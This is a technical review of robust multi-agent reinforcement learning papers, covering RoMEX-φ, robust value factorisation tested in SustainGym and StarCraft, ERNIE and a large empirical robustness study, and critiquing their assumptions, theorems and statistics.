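The formula has no explicit S or ∏A_i, which Ghosh and colleagues present as a way to mitigate the curse of multiagency. However, the sample bound contains M², and they calculate that M is about S∏A_i for tabular games. M can be much smaller when the game has structure. In a linear game, for example, it is proportional to the number of features if the data cover them well, but the table above shows that there may be millions of features.

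The coverage coefficient C_cov grows with the number of joint actions even when M doesn't. It bounds how much more often any candidate policy visits a state and joint action under its worst-case dynamics than the agents have visited them on average so far. Suppose that every episode starts in the same state and that the candidates include all deterministic policies. For each joint action, some candidate always plays it at the start, so the agents must have started at least a fraction 1/C_cov of past episodes with it. These fractions can't add up to more than 1, so C_cov is at least ∏A_i. With eight agents and five actions each, C_cov is at least 390,625, and the sample bound contains its square. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the support restriction makes C_cov finite, but that restriction limits only which next states the uncertain dynamics can produce. It doesn't make the agents try every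 joint action, so the theorem in effect assumes the exploration that the algorithm was supposed to provide.

L still depends on the number of states. With S states and H steps, agent i has A_i^(SH) deterministic policies, so the logarithm of the number of joint policies is SH Σ ln A_i. This logarithm is about 12,900 in the eight-agent example. If there are infinitely many states, it is infinite unless the developer restricts the candidate policies in advance.

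In the tabular version of the running example with two agents, the first term of the sample bound is 2.5 billion transitions. The second term is about 4 × 10¹⁶ with C_cov at its minimum of 25. Both far exceed MORNAVI's 50 million, although Ghosh and colleagues don't claim to improve on specialised tabular methods.

Two other requirements would be difficult to meet with a neural network. The first is completeness, which requires the function class to contain the robust backup of each of its functions under every joint policy. A larger network doesn't guarantee this, because the condition then has to hold for more functions. The second concerns the error ε_dual. It is added only once in the bound, but in the proof it arises in every episode, so a fixed error should contribute an amount proportional to K.

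The algorithm is computationally infeasible even for small games. Before every episode, it fits two functions for each agent, step and policy. A game with two agents, five actions per agent, 100 states and ten steps has about 10¹³⁹⁸ deterministic joint policies. If each agent were limited to 100 candidate policies, eight agents would still have 10¹⁶ combinations.

### The four-agent experiment

Ghosh and colleagues tested a simplified version on a game called Risky-Coordination, with four agents and two steps. At the first step, each agent sees a random context and chooses a safe or a risky action. If a fraction x of the agents take the risk, they fall into a trap with probability (0.6 + σ)x, where σ, the shift in the dynamics, is zero in training. If they avoid the trap, the reward tends to increase with x. The reward arrives at the second step, which ends the episode.

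Each agent learned independently, with its own value network and dual network, because the equilibrium solver and the list of joint policies would have required too many computing resources. The researchers compared RoMEX-φ with MORNAVI and with MAMEX, a non-robust version of the same program. RoMEX-φ and MORNAVI trained with a radius of 0.3. The researchers then froze the policies and tested them at shifts from 0 to 0.5, with three random seeds and 200 episodes per seed.

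Without a shift, MAMEX earned 0.392 and RoMEX-φ earned 0.338. They earned the same at a shift of about 0.1. At 0.4, where the trap is certain if all four agents take the risk, MAMEX fell to 0.063 and RoMEX-φ only to 0.277. MORNAVI fell from about 0.367 to 0.156 over the whole range. It did about as well as RoMEX-φ near the training radius and worse at larger shifts.

A second test varied the training radius, with ten contexts per agent, three seeds and 50 episodes per seed:

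| Training radius | Return with no shift | Return at a shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAMEX) | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

Most of the benefit came from raising the radius from 0 to 0.1, and the results at 0.2 and above are too close to rank. In a third test, widening the dual network's hidden layers from 8 to 256 units reduced its approximation error from 0.224 to 0.099. The remaining error is still well above zero, which matters if it recurs in every episode.

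The experiment supports robust training in this game, with slightly lower returns when the simulator is accurate. It provides little evidence about scale. Ten contexts for each of four agents make 10,000 combinations, but the contexts affect neither the transitions nor the rewards. The networks only had to learn to ignore them, whereas a tabular method would have to estimate each combination separately. The game also has only 16 joint actions, and the shift in the test affects the same trap that the worst-case training prepares for. Ghosh and colleagues call the study a controlled validation of the mechanism, not a comprehensive benchmark. They measured returns, so the results don't show how close the learned policies were to a robust equilibrium, which is what the theorem is about.

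## Cooperative teams: a robust guarantee and its tests in building control and StarCraft

Much of the difficulty in the earlier sections comes from agents having different interests. If all agents receive the same reward and guard against the same set of models, a joint policy with the highest worst-case return is a robust Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise that return alone. Planning becomes a robust problem for a single decision-maker who chooses the joint actions, and it requires no equilibrium solver. But the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of agents, and each agent usually sees only part of the state. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems and tests its method in a building simulator and in StarCraft II.

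### Training together, acting apart

The standard model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, agent i receives an observation and acts on its history h_i, the record of what it has observed and done. The team receives one reward r(s, a), discounted by γ per step. Developers commonly use centralised training with decentralised execution. The training program can use every agent's history and action, but after deployment each agent acts only on its own history, without communicating.

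Value factorisation makes this possible. Let Q_tot(h, a) be the team's expected return if it takes joint action a at joint history h and acts optimally afterwards. Each agent also gets a function Q_i(h_i, a_i) of its own history and action. These functions satisfy the individual-global-max condition, IGM, if the agents' individually best actions together form a best joint action for the team. Ten agents with four actions each then compare 40 numbers in total, not a million. Three methods impose this in different ways:

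- VDN (value decomposition networks) makes Q_tot the sum of the Q_i.
- QMIX combines the Q_i in a mixing network whose output never falls when one of them rises. A second network sets the mixing weights from the full state and keeps them non-negative.
- QTRAN learns Q_tot separately. The sum of the Q_i, plus a correction that depends only on the history, must equal Q_tot at the agents' chosen joint action and be at least as large everywhere else.

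The two teammates from an earlier section earn 10 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y and 0 otherwise. VDN can't represent these values, because a sum would require 10 + 1 to equal 0 + 0. QMIX can't either, because each agent's better action depends on what the other does. QTRAN can, for example with each agent valuing X at 5 and Y at 0.5. The sums are then 10 when both choose X, 5.5 when they choose differently and 1 when both choose Y. These match the true value for the chosen joint action and are never below the true values for the others.

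### Why separate worst cases mislead a team

The obvious way to make such a team robust is to let each agent take the worst case of its own Q_i. Qu and colleagues show with a small example that this can fail. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the uncertainty set contains two models. The team's values, up to a common factor, are:

| Joint action | Model A | Model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
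| 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In both models, the team's value is the sum of the agents' individual values. In model A, agent 1 values its two actions at 0 and 0.3, and agent 2 values its actions at 0.7 and 0.4. In model B, agent 1's values are 0.2 and 0.1, and agent 2's are 0.5 and 0.6. If each agent keeps the lower of the two models' values for each action, agent 1 is left with 0 and 0.1 and chooses action 2, while agent 2 is left with 0.5 and 0.4 and chooses action 1. Together they play (2, 1), which guarantees 0.6, although (1, 1) and (2, 2) both guarantee 0.7.

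The result also depends on how the team value is split between the agents, which is arbitrary. In model A, subtracting 1 from both of agent 1's values and adding 1 to both of agent 2's leaves every team value unchanged. But agent 1's worst case is then always model A, agent 2's is always model B, and the agents correctly choose (2, 2). The team values therefore don't determine an agent's separate worst case.

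### One worst case for the whole team

Qu and colleagues instead require that the agents' individually best actions form a joint action with the highest robust value. They call this condition DrIGM, for distributionally robust IGM. Their first theorem shows that the condition holds if every agent uses its ordinary values under the same model, and that model is a worst case for ā, the joint action with the highest robust value.

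The recipe as stated is incomplete, because a model that is worst for ā need not be worst for the other joint actions. In the example, if ā is (1, 1), both models give it 0.7, so either qualifies as the worst. The agents would choose (2, 1) under model A and (1, 2) under model B, and (1, 2) has the lowest guarantee in the table. When Qu and colleagues apply the theorem to this example, they reach the right answer only by combining one agent's values from model A with the other's from model B, so the agents no longer share a worst-case model.

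The theorem assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular, but the two-model set in the example is not. A rectangular set would also contain the model that combines the worst row for every joint action. If all agents use that model, its values are the robust values, and DrIGM holds whenever those values satisfy IGM. In the example, the combined model has the values in the last column. VDN can't represent them because 0.7 + 0.7 differs from 0.4 + 0.6, nor can QMIX, because agent 1's better action depends on agent 2's. QTRAN's condition holds only if both agents are indifferent between their actions, so they would coordinate only by chance.

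The second theorem covers VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. If every model in the uncertainty set satisfies the architecture's condition, the robust individual values satisfy DrIGM. This premise almost never holds for VDN, because a rectangular set allows the transitions after one joint action to change while the rest stay the same. Such a change alters a single entry in a table like the one above, so the joint values can no longer be written as a sum of individual values.

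Qu and colleagues remark that a weaker premise is enough, since only the worst-case model has to factorise, and that can be easier than factorising the nominal model. In another of their examples, the nominal values of the four joint actions are 0.7, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5, which can't be written as a sum of per-agent values. In the worst-case model all four are worth 0.4, which is easy to write as such a sum. But the robust agents then have no reason to pick the joint action that earns 1.0 when the simulator is right.

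According to the third theorem, if the test environment lies in the uncertainty set, then

robust Q_tot(h, a) ≤ Q_tot(h, a) in the test environment

for every joint history and joint action. This follows at once from the definition of a minimum and doesn't involve factorisation. The right-hand side, as Qu and colleagues define it, is the return of a team that goes on to act optimally for the test environment, which a deployed team wouldn't know how to do. A developer would rather have a bound on what the robust team itself earns. The robust Bellman equation supplies one, because with a rectangular set the robust policy earns at least its robust value in every model the set contains.

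### What the guarantee assumes

A team gets this protection only if several conditions hold together:

- The agents' joint observations reveal the full state. This doesn't ensure that each agent's own history tells it what to do. If the best heating for one room depends on a temperature that only another agent sees, no individual functions can satisfy IGM at every joint history.
- The values factorise in the chosen form, for every model in the set as the theorems state it, or at least for the worst one.
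- The uncertainty set is rectangular over joint histories and joint actions. In a building, such a set lets the weather switch from one climate to another every five minutes.
- There is a fail state that pays nothing, as in MORNAVI's theorem for TV sets, or at least the lowest robust value is zero. The training formulas need this, because they drop the term for the worst state's value.
- The test environment belongs to the set.

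### From exact values to neural networks

The three theorems describe exact robust values. The algorithms train neural networks to approximate them, and Qu and colleagues prove neither that the training converges nor how much data it needs. There are six algorithms, one for each combination of the three architectures with TV or contamination sets. All of them repeat the same steps:

1. Each agent runs its history through a recurrent network and takes the action with the highest value, or occasionally a random one. The program stores the transition.
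2. The program draws a batch of stored transitions and combines the agents' values into Q_tot(h, a).
3. At the next joint history, each agent picks its best action. A copy of the networks, which the program updates only now and then, gives the team value Q′ of that joint action.
4. The program adjusts the networks to reduce the squared difference between Q_tot(h, a) and a robust target.

With contamination sets the target is r + γ(1 − θ)Q′. With TV sets it is

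r + γ[(1 − σ)η − max{η − Q′, 0}],

where a separate dual network learns the cap η for each state and joint action, much as RoMEX-φ does. QTRAN adds two penalties for violating its own condition.

VDN and QMIX networks satisfy the alignment condition by construction, so the agents' choices agree with the network's Q_tot even when Q_tot is far from the true robust value.

As in Jiao and Li's method, contamination only lowers the discount factor, here from γ to γ(1 − θ). In the building task, γ is about 0.9965, giving an effective horizon of 288 steps, or one day. The horizon falls to about 74 steps with θ = 0.01 and to fewer than ten with θ = 0.1. Any benefit from this version could therefore also be obtained by planning less far ahead.

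*Data-Driven Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a cooperative method with a convergence proof. Its agents maximise the average of their individual rewards, with transitions in an uncertainty set around an unknown Markov decision process. The method, a robust form of Q-learning, is fully decentralised. It learns from a single continuous run and needs neither a simulator that can restart from any state nor an estimated transition model. Wang and colleagues prove that it converges to the policy with the best worst-case performance, and they bound the number of samples it needs. It takes no more computation or memory than ordinary multi-agent Q-learning. Qu and colleagues address a harder setting, in which agents see only their own histories and receive a single team reward, but they do not provide such a proof.

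### Worst cases from a list of demand patterns

The robust baseline in the building tests comes from *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025), which builds its uncertainty set from historical data rather than using a ball around a nominal model. The task is set in a simulated Amazon sorting warehouse, where robots carry packages to chutes and each chute serves one destination at a time. If a destination has too few chutes, its packages recirculate through the system. Each destination is an agent that can request up to ten new chutes every five minutes. The team value is a VDN-style sum of the agents' values, and an integer programme finds the best joint request that the free chutes can meet.

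The number of packages for each destination and their arrival times are uncertain. Liu and colleagues sort four years of data into 21 groups by week number and estimate a distribution for each. The uncertainty set contains all mixtures of these distributions. Expected reward is linear in the mixture, so the worst mixture is always one of the 21 groups. Training with a search over all 21 would take about 924 hours on a machine with 64 virtual processors, so they train a predictor to pick the group with the lowest immediate reward for a given state and joint action.

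Liu and colleagues' robust Bellman equation assumes that demand affects only the rewards, but in the large warehouse it also affects the transitions. They describe the exact worst case there as intractable and approximate it by letting a single group determine both the reward and the next state. The problem is easier than they suggest, because the expected future value is also linear in the mixture, so checking the 21 groups is still enough. Using one group for both is also the more natural definition, since the same packages determine the reward and the next state. However, the predictor ranks groups by immediate reward, so it could miss one that mainly lowers later rewards. They report an approximation error below 0.57%.

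The cleanest evidence comes from a small simulation with 20 destinations and ten chutes, in which the ordinary and robust methods trained for 300 episodes on the same nine demand patterns:

| Training method | Packages recirculated |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.16% |
| Robust, random group at each step | 1.56% |
| Robust, predicted worst group | 0.56% |
| Robust, search over all groups | 0.55% |
| Separate policy for each group | 0.53% |

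Training with the predictor took less than 300 seconds, compared with at least 2,900 for the full search. In the large simulation, with 120 destinations and 187 chutes, the robust policy lowered the recirculation rate by 80% on average across the 21 groups, and the number of recirculated packages by 34%. But the ordinary policy there had trained only on the fourth year's data, and the robust one on patterns from several years, so some of the improvement may come from the more varied data rather than the worst-case objective. Liu and colleagues also report consistent performance on demand patterns outside the uncertainty set.

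### Heating and cooling in SustainGym

SustainGym is a suite of simulators for energy-related control tasks. In its building task, each agent controls the heating and cooling of one zone. It sees that zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, and the heat from sunlight and from the occupants. An episode is one day in five-minute steps. The reward penalises energy use and distance from the target temperatures:

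r = −(1 − β)‖a‖ − β‖T_target − T‖,

where a is the vector of heating actions, T the vector of zone temperatures and β a fixed weight.

The training formula counts the worst state as zero, but this reward is never positive, so a state with zero reward forever would be the best state in the building. Suppose that every likely next state has value −10 and the worst state has value −20. With σ = 0.1, the correct TV backup is −11, but the training formula gives −9, which is higher than even the non-robust backup of −10. The −9 assumes that η can be negative, as the dual network allows. The printed formula restricts η to non-negative values, which would give −10. With a free η, the error is the same for every action, so in an exact calculation the agents would still choose correctly, but the learned value is no longer a guaranteed minimum. Adding a large enough constant to every reward would fix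 this, but Qu and colleagues describe such a shift only for reporting results.

All methods except the group-robust baseline trained on days 1 to 200 in Tucson for 600 episodes, or about 173,000 steps, with five random seeds. The program updated the copy of the networks that supplies Q′ every 25,000 steps, or six times, and each update extends the values one step further into the future. With these settings, the final values reflect roughly seven steps, or 35 minutes, of a day-long task. The networks would then be far from the exact robust values in the theorems.

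Qu and colleagues compared their algorithms with ordinary VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, and with the method of Liu and colleagues. Qu's team call this method GroupDR and extend it to all three architectures. They trained GroupDR on five climates. They trained no method on the sixth, New York, whose climate differs most from Tucson's.

In the first test, the trained agents ran in all six climates. Qu and colleagues report that the robust versions consistently did better than both baselines and kept relatively high returns as the climate moved further from Tucson's. GroupDR's results hardly varied with the climate. The second test stayed in Tucson but used days 400 to 600, and the third used the same days in New York. The scores below are means with standard errors, on a scale where 1 means no penalty at all and 0 means a return of −9,000:

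| Test and method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson, ordinary | 0.877 ± 0.012 | 0.895 ± 0.008 | 0.816 ± 0.036 |
| Tucson, GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.040 | 0.499 ± 0.022 | 0.508 ± 0.048 |
| Tucson, TV | 0.898 ± 0.008 | 0.916 ± 0.006 | 0.861 ± 0.006 |
| Tucson, contamination | 0.869 ± 0.013 | 0.911 ± 0.005 | 0.825 ± 0.028 |
| New York, ordinary | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
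| New York, GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| New York, TV | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| New York, contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

The TV versions beat ordinary training in all six comparisons. The largest gain was with VDN in New York, where the total penalty fell by a third, from about 5,040 to 3,360. With QMIX in New York, it fell by only 8%. The contamination versions did better in five of the six comparisons and slightly worse with VDN in Tucson. Only two of the twelve differences exceed twice their standard error: TV with VDN in New York and TV with QMIX in Tucson. Five seeds are too few to establish most of the other differences individually, though all but one are improvements.

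GroupDR did much worse than ordinary training in Tucson, but with VDN in New York it matched the TV version and beat the contamination version. It is an awkward baseline for this task because it searches for the climate with the worst immediate reward. By the printed formula, that reward depends only on the current temperatures and actions, so it is the same in every climate, and the weather hurts performance through the transitions.

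The seasonal shift in the second test may also be milder than it sounds. If the day numbers are consecutive calendar days, days 400 to 600 fall at the same time of year as days 35 to 235, and most of them are within the training season.

Qu and colleagues chose the radius by training in Tucson and comparing results in Tampa and Honolulu. Both cities are also test climates in the first experiment, so the results there are not fully independent of the tuning, though the New York results are. A developer copying this procedure needs at least a couple of shifted environments to tune on.

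In several cases the robust agents also outperformed the ordinary agents in the training climate. Qu and colleagues suggest that robustness reduces errors caused by partial observation and decentralised action. A robust policy can't beat an optimal policy in the nominal model, so the ordinary agents must have fallen short of the optimum. A shorter effective horizon may simply have made the task easier to learn.

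### StarCraft with noisy observations

The second benchmark is SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of learning agents fights units controlled by the game. Qu and colleagues used 3s_vs_5z, one of the benchmark's hard maps. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range. The fail-state assumption is more natural here than in building control, since a team that has lost all its units can receive no further reward.

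The test added random error with a standard deviation of 0.75 to each agent's observation of every enemy's normalised position, a large error on a scale from about −1 to 1. The game still responded to actions as it had in training, so the theorems apply only if this observation noise can be expressed as a change in the transitions between histories.

Qu and colleagues tested only the contamination version, with VDN and QMIX. They left out QTRAN because earlier work had found it does poorly on this benchmark. They measured the win rate over 32 battles after every 10,000 training steps, again with five seeds. With a small θ, the robust agents won significantly more often under noise than the ordinary ones. As θ grew, the improvement rose and then fell. Qu and colleagues attribute the decline to excessive caution, but it could equally come from agents looking too few steps ahead to win a long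 fight, because θ enters this algorithm only through the discount factor γ(1 − θ).

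## What experiments on changed dynamics show

Qu and colleagues ran their method in established simulators, but four of the papers that prove the sample bounds have no experiment section. One of them, *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024), proves upper and lower bounds for contamination sets that match up to logarithmic factors when the number of agents is fixed. Its algorithm also finds a robust Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. For the two-agent running example with θ = 0.2, the leading term is only 20 million transitions, so a first test would take little compute.

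| Paper | Test | What changed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (DR-NVI) | Worked example only, the fishing game | Chance of punishment | Equilibria, by calculation |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues (Robust-Q-FTRL) | None | – | – |
| Jiao and Li | None | – | – |
| Gai and Shi | None | – | – |
| Farhat and colleagues (MORNAVI) | Constructed game, two agents | Transition probabilities | Return |
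| Zheng and Lin (DR-CCE-LSI) | Constructed game, two players | Probability of failure | Return |
| Ghosh and colleagues (RoMEX-φ) | Constructed game, four agents | Probability of a trap | Return |
| Zhang and colleagues | Particle-world benchmarks | Rewards only | Return |
| Qu and colleagues | SustainGym and SMAC | Climate and season; observation noise | Return and win rate |

Wang lists only theoretical results among the contributions of the November 2026 paper. The researchers designed the three constructed games themselves.

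Return is also a poor substitute for the equilibrium gap, which the theorems bound, because a higher return can come with a larger gap. For the two teammates who earn 10 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y and nothing otherwise, always choosing Y gives a return of 1 and a gap of zero. If each instead chooses X nine times in ten, the return is 8.11, but either could raise it to 9 by always choosing X, so the gap is 0.89.

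### Noisy rewards in 2020

Zhang and colleagues' experiments are the oldest in the table and are mainly of historical interest here. They tested a neural actor-critic method, in which one network chooses an agent's actions and another estimates their value, rather than the robust Nash Q-learning that their convergence theorem covers. Wang likewise attributes the convergence guarantee to the Q-learning algorithm and mentions the actor-critic method separately.

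Zhang and colleagues used particles moving in a plane as the agents, in both cooperative and competitive tasks. They added random noise to the rewards but did not change the dynamics, and reported that the robust method outperformed methods that ignored the uncertainty.

### ERNIE and smooth policies

Alexander Bukharin and co-authors took a different approach in 2023 with ERNIE, a method that makes policies change gradually. If two observations are close, the agent should choose its actions with similar probabilities. A policy has Lipschitz constant L if moving the observation by a distance δ changes the action probabilities by at most Lδ. ERNIE keeps this constant small by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

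max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(π(o + δ), π(o)).

Here o is the observation and D measures the difference between two action distributions. At each update, the program searches for the small disturbance that most changes the agent's behaviour, then adjusts the policy to reduce that change. This can make training unstable, so Bukharin and co-authors also give a version in which the policy update accounts for how the disturbance will change in response.

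The theory shows that, in a sufficiently smooth environment, some policy is both smooth and close to optimal. The penalty is therefore reasonable, since it need not reduce performance much. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that neural training will find such a policy.

Smoothness directly addresses observation noise, because a small error in the agent's observation causes only a small change in its action. Its link to changed dynamics is weaker. In the four-agent trap game of Ghosh and colleagues, a policy that always takes the risky action has a Lipschitz constant of zero, the smoothest possible, yet it falls into the trap every time once the shift reaches 0.4. ERNIE has to combine smoothness with good nominal performance, and neither goal requires finding the worst transition model.

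Bukharin and co-authors tested ERNIE, which adds a general-purpose penalty to existing algorithms, in a traffic simulator where agents control the lights at neighbouring junctions. After training, they changed conditions such as car speeds, traffic flow and the road layout, and in separate tests they added observation noise. They also ran tests in particle worlds. ERNIE generally outperformed the same algorithms without the penalty. This is evidence that the penalty can help with shifts it wasn't designed for, but the tests measured returns and did not check a worst-case guarantee over a specified uncertainty set.

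### The 82,620-experiment study

The largest study here is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which Simin Li and co-authors published in October 2025. They trained teams with three ordinary neural methods, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, and then tested the fixed policies under 13 types of uncertainty. The study took about 230,000 hours on consumer graphics cards.

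Six of the thirteen types of disturbance affect what agents observe, six affect what they do, and one changes the environment. Disturbances to observations and actions are random, greedy (chosen to do the most damage at that moment) or learned by a trained attacker, and each of these kinds affects either one agent or all of them.

For each type of disturbance, the researchers measured robustness, which is the return while the disturbance continues, and resilience, which is the return when a new episode starts from the disturbed state with no further disturbance. Together with one test under training conditions, this makes 27 settings. The reported total of 82,620 experiments is the product of five random seeds, 27 settings, 18 tasks and 34 model variants. Only one of the 27 settings has agents acting in a changed environment, and it accounts for 3,060 of the experiments.

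The tasks come from four environments that the paper calls "real-world". All four are simulators, built around real robots or real data:

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents control | Examples of what varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexHand | 6 | A pair of robot hands | Starting positions and joint speeds, weight of the rotation reward |
| Quads | 6 | A swarm of small drones | Obstacle size and density, collision radius, collision penalties |
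| Traffic | 3 | Traffic lights or vehicles | Initial traffic density, speed and acceleration limits |
| Voltage | 3 | Inverters of solar panels | Solar output, demand, voltage limits, strength of control actions |

Many of these variations are not changes in dynamics. Six of the nine DexHand parameters concern how the hands start. Three of the nine Quads parameters are rewards or penalties, and one is the length of the episode. Another is how often the training program samples past experience, which can't affect a policy that has finished training. Simin Li and co-authors give mass as an example of a parameter they vary, but their list doesn't include it.

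The voltage ranges may also create impossible targets. The lower limit runs from 0.65 to 1.25 and the upper limit from 0.705 to 1.305. If the program draws both independently and uniformly, as the description suggests, the lower limit exceeds the upper one about 41% of the time, and no voltage can satisfy both. The worst result in these tasks might therefore come from an impossible target rather than from a power grid that is hard to control.

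### The worst of 50 runs

For the environment test, the researchers drew 50 parameter settings at random, ran an episode with each and recorded the lowest return. This minimum is closer to the theory than their formal definition of robustness, which averages over the disturbances, but it still differs from a robust value in several ways.

A robust value is the lowest *expected* return, whereas the lowest return from 50 single runs also depends on chance. If returns were normally distributed and the parameters had no effect, the worst of 50 runs would still fall about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean on average. A team whose returns varied more between runs would therefore look less robust than a steadier one, even if changed parameters affected both equally.

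Random sampling can also miss the worst case. If a dangerous combination of parameters takes up 1% of the range, 50 draws miss it about 60% of the time. Each setting also stays fixed for a whole episode, while a rectangular uncertainty set allows the dynamics to change at every step. Testing with fixed settings is probably more realistic for a wrongly measured physical constant, but a good score is only weak evidence about the guarantee for a TV ball of a given radius.

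### Good agents and changed environments

Model variants that did well under training conditions also tended to do well in the changed environments. The correlations were highly significant, above 0.88 for robustness and above 0.95 for resilience. This suggests that, for changes like these, a developer can gain some robustness just by improving a team's performance under training conditions.

I would expect part of that correlation in almost any such study, though.

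Some of the 34 variants use settings that teams learn little with, and those teams will do poorly in every environment. So the correlation doesn't show whether, among competent teams, the best one in the simulator is also the safest choice in other environments.

Across the other types of uncertainty, the link between ordinary performance and robustness weakened as the disturbance did more damage. This trend was strong (r = 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience). For environment changes alone, the correlation was 0.99 for robustness but was not statistically significant. A correlation that high can miss the usual 5% threshold only if it comes from three data points, presumably one per algorithm. It therefore remains open whether the link also weakens as environment changes do more damage.

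In one of the study's drone examples, an unfamiliar starting point caused more trouble than a changed environment, which shows why robustness and resilience need separate tests. Two drones still reached their shared goal, with minor collisions, when there were more and larger obstacles than in training. When they instead started near the goal in the normal environment, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to hold their position.

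### Robustness to one disturbance and another

Simin Li and co-authors conclude that robustness does not carry over between three categories of uncertainty, which are observation, action and environment. They checked whether the variants that did well under one type of uncertainty also did well under another, and found significantly lower correlations between types in different categories than between types in the same category. They call the categories "uncorrelated" in a heading, which is stronger than the test supports, since a lower correlation need not be zero.

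The statistical analysis may also have counted every pair twice, since thirteen types form 78 different pairs but the reported degrees of freedom imply 156 observations. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistic for robustness, from 9.53 to about 4.7, which would still be significant at the 5% level.

The researchers also report that robustness to a disturbance of one agent doesn't carry over to a disturbance of all agents, but this finding is more fragile. If the same double counting occurred here, the statistic would fall from 4.36 to about 2.1 and would no longer be significant. The single-agent disturbances were also generally larger, with a budget of 0.2 instead of 0.1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of agents disturbed from the effect of the disturbance's size.

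These correlations come from teams that had no robust training, so they don't show how well a team trained against bad dynamics would cope with bad sensors. The advice to test each kind of uncertainty separately doesn't depend on them, because no theoretical guarantee carries over from one kind to another.

### Tuning can matter more than the algorithm

The 34 variants differ in their hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or network size. The researchers changed one of 15 hyperparameters at a time. In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter affected performance more than switching between the three algorithms.

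One change that helped on average across cooperation (the return under training conditions), robustness and resilience was giving the critic, the network that estimates values, a higher learning rate than the network that chooses actions. Two standard techniques hurt: generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which smooths estimates of how good an action was, and PopArt, which rescales the values that the critic learns. These results depend heavily on the task. In a benchmark where six agents control a simulated running robot, turning GAE off cut MAPPO's return from 19,273 to 6,629.

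Early stopping also performed well, partly because of how the program selected models. It saved the version of each model with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience, as measured during training. The final version was one of the candidates, so the selected version could hardly score lower than it on that sum. A developer can use this method only with access to realistic disturbances before deployment.

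The study's test of discount factors is, unintentionally, the closest it comes to testing a robust objective backed by a theorem. Training for a contamination set only multiplies the discount factor by 1 − θ, so lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect as choosing θ ≈ 0.09, and lowering it to 0.95 corresponds to θ ≈ 0.04. A lower discount factor had no consistent benefit on its own. It helped in combination with other changes, mainly in DexHand and Voltage, where episodes are short. These results give little reason to expect a general improvement from contamination sets.

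Finally, the researchers picked the best combination of settings for each task and reported average improvements of 52.60% in cooperation, 34.78% in robustness and 60.34% in resilience. These percentages are relative to the default model's advantage over an untrained one, so an improvement of 100% would double that advantage. Choosing the best of many settings and then reporting its score on the same disturbances tends to overstate the benefit.

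The results for ERNIE are less exposed to this problem, because the researchers reused settings they had selected for the ordinary algorithms. Compared with ERNIE at default settings, the tuned version improved by 89.43% in cooperation, 65.83% in robustness and 82.96% in resilience. Both versions are ERNIE, so the comparison doesn't show how much the smoothness penalty contributes. The robustness figure also covers every type of uncertainty, not just changed environments.

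Comparing a robust method with an ordinary one therefore requires tuning both equally carefully. A 20% improvement over a baseline with default settings could easily come from the settings. The study did not test DR-NVI, MORNAVI or any other algorithm with a proved bound on the equilibrium gap, so it offers no evidence for or against them.

### Benchmark suites

Two software suites are meant to standardise tests of this kind. Simin Li and co-authors describe them together as tools for single-agent and multi-agent learning, but the suites differ greatly in what they offer for multi-agent dynamics.

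The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which Adil Zouitine and co-authors released in 2024, has six tasks in which one agent controls a simulated robot. It specifies ranges for physical parameters such as masses and friction, and measures the worst performance over those ranges. This is a clean way to test the effect of a wrong physical constant, and varying these parameters is much closer to changing the dynamics than varying most of the DexHand parameters. A multi-agent researcher could copy the design but would have to supply multi-agent games.

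Robust Gymnasium, by Shangding Gu and co-authors, also dates from 2024 and covers more than 60 tasks, including multi-agent ones. All four DR-NVI authors helped create it. Users can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, during training or afterwards. In the multi-agent tasks, several agents control different joints of one robot and share a reward. These tasks suit cooperative methods such as Qu and colleagues', but they don't include the conflicts of interest that make robust equilibria hard to compute.

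The code from the 82,620-experiment study is a third option. It supports StarCraft, particle worlds, simulated football and multi-agent robot control in addition to the four main environments. To add an environment, a user only has to write two functions, one to start an episode and one to advance it by a step, and can pass in changed parameters. Adding a trained policy takes three functions, which load it, prepare it for an episode and return its action probabilities. A robust policy stored as a table would fit this interface as well as a neural network does, but the suite would score it by its return, not by its equilibrium gap.

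## Why the theorems and the benchmark tests rarely meet

Researchers cannot simply run DR-NVI on StarCraft and measure the equilibrium gap. Theorists state some of the reasons in their papers, and others are inferences from what the theorems and benchmarks require. Several of these obstacles disappear in small games.

### State tables, sample counts and solvers

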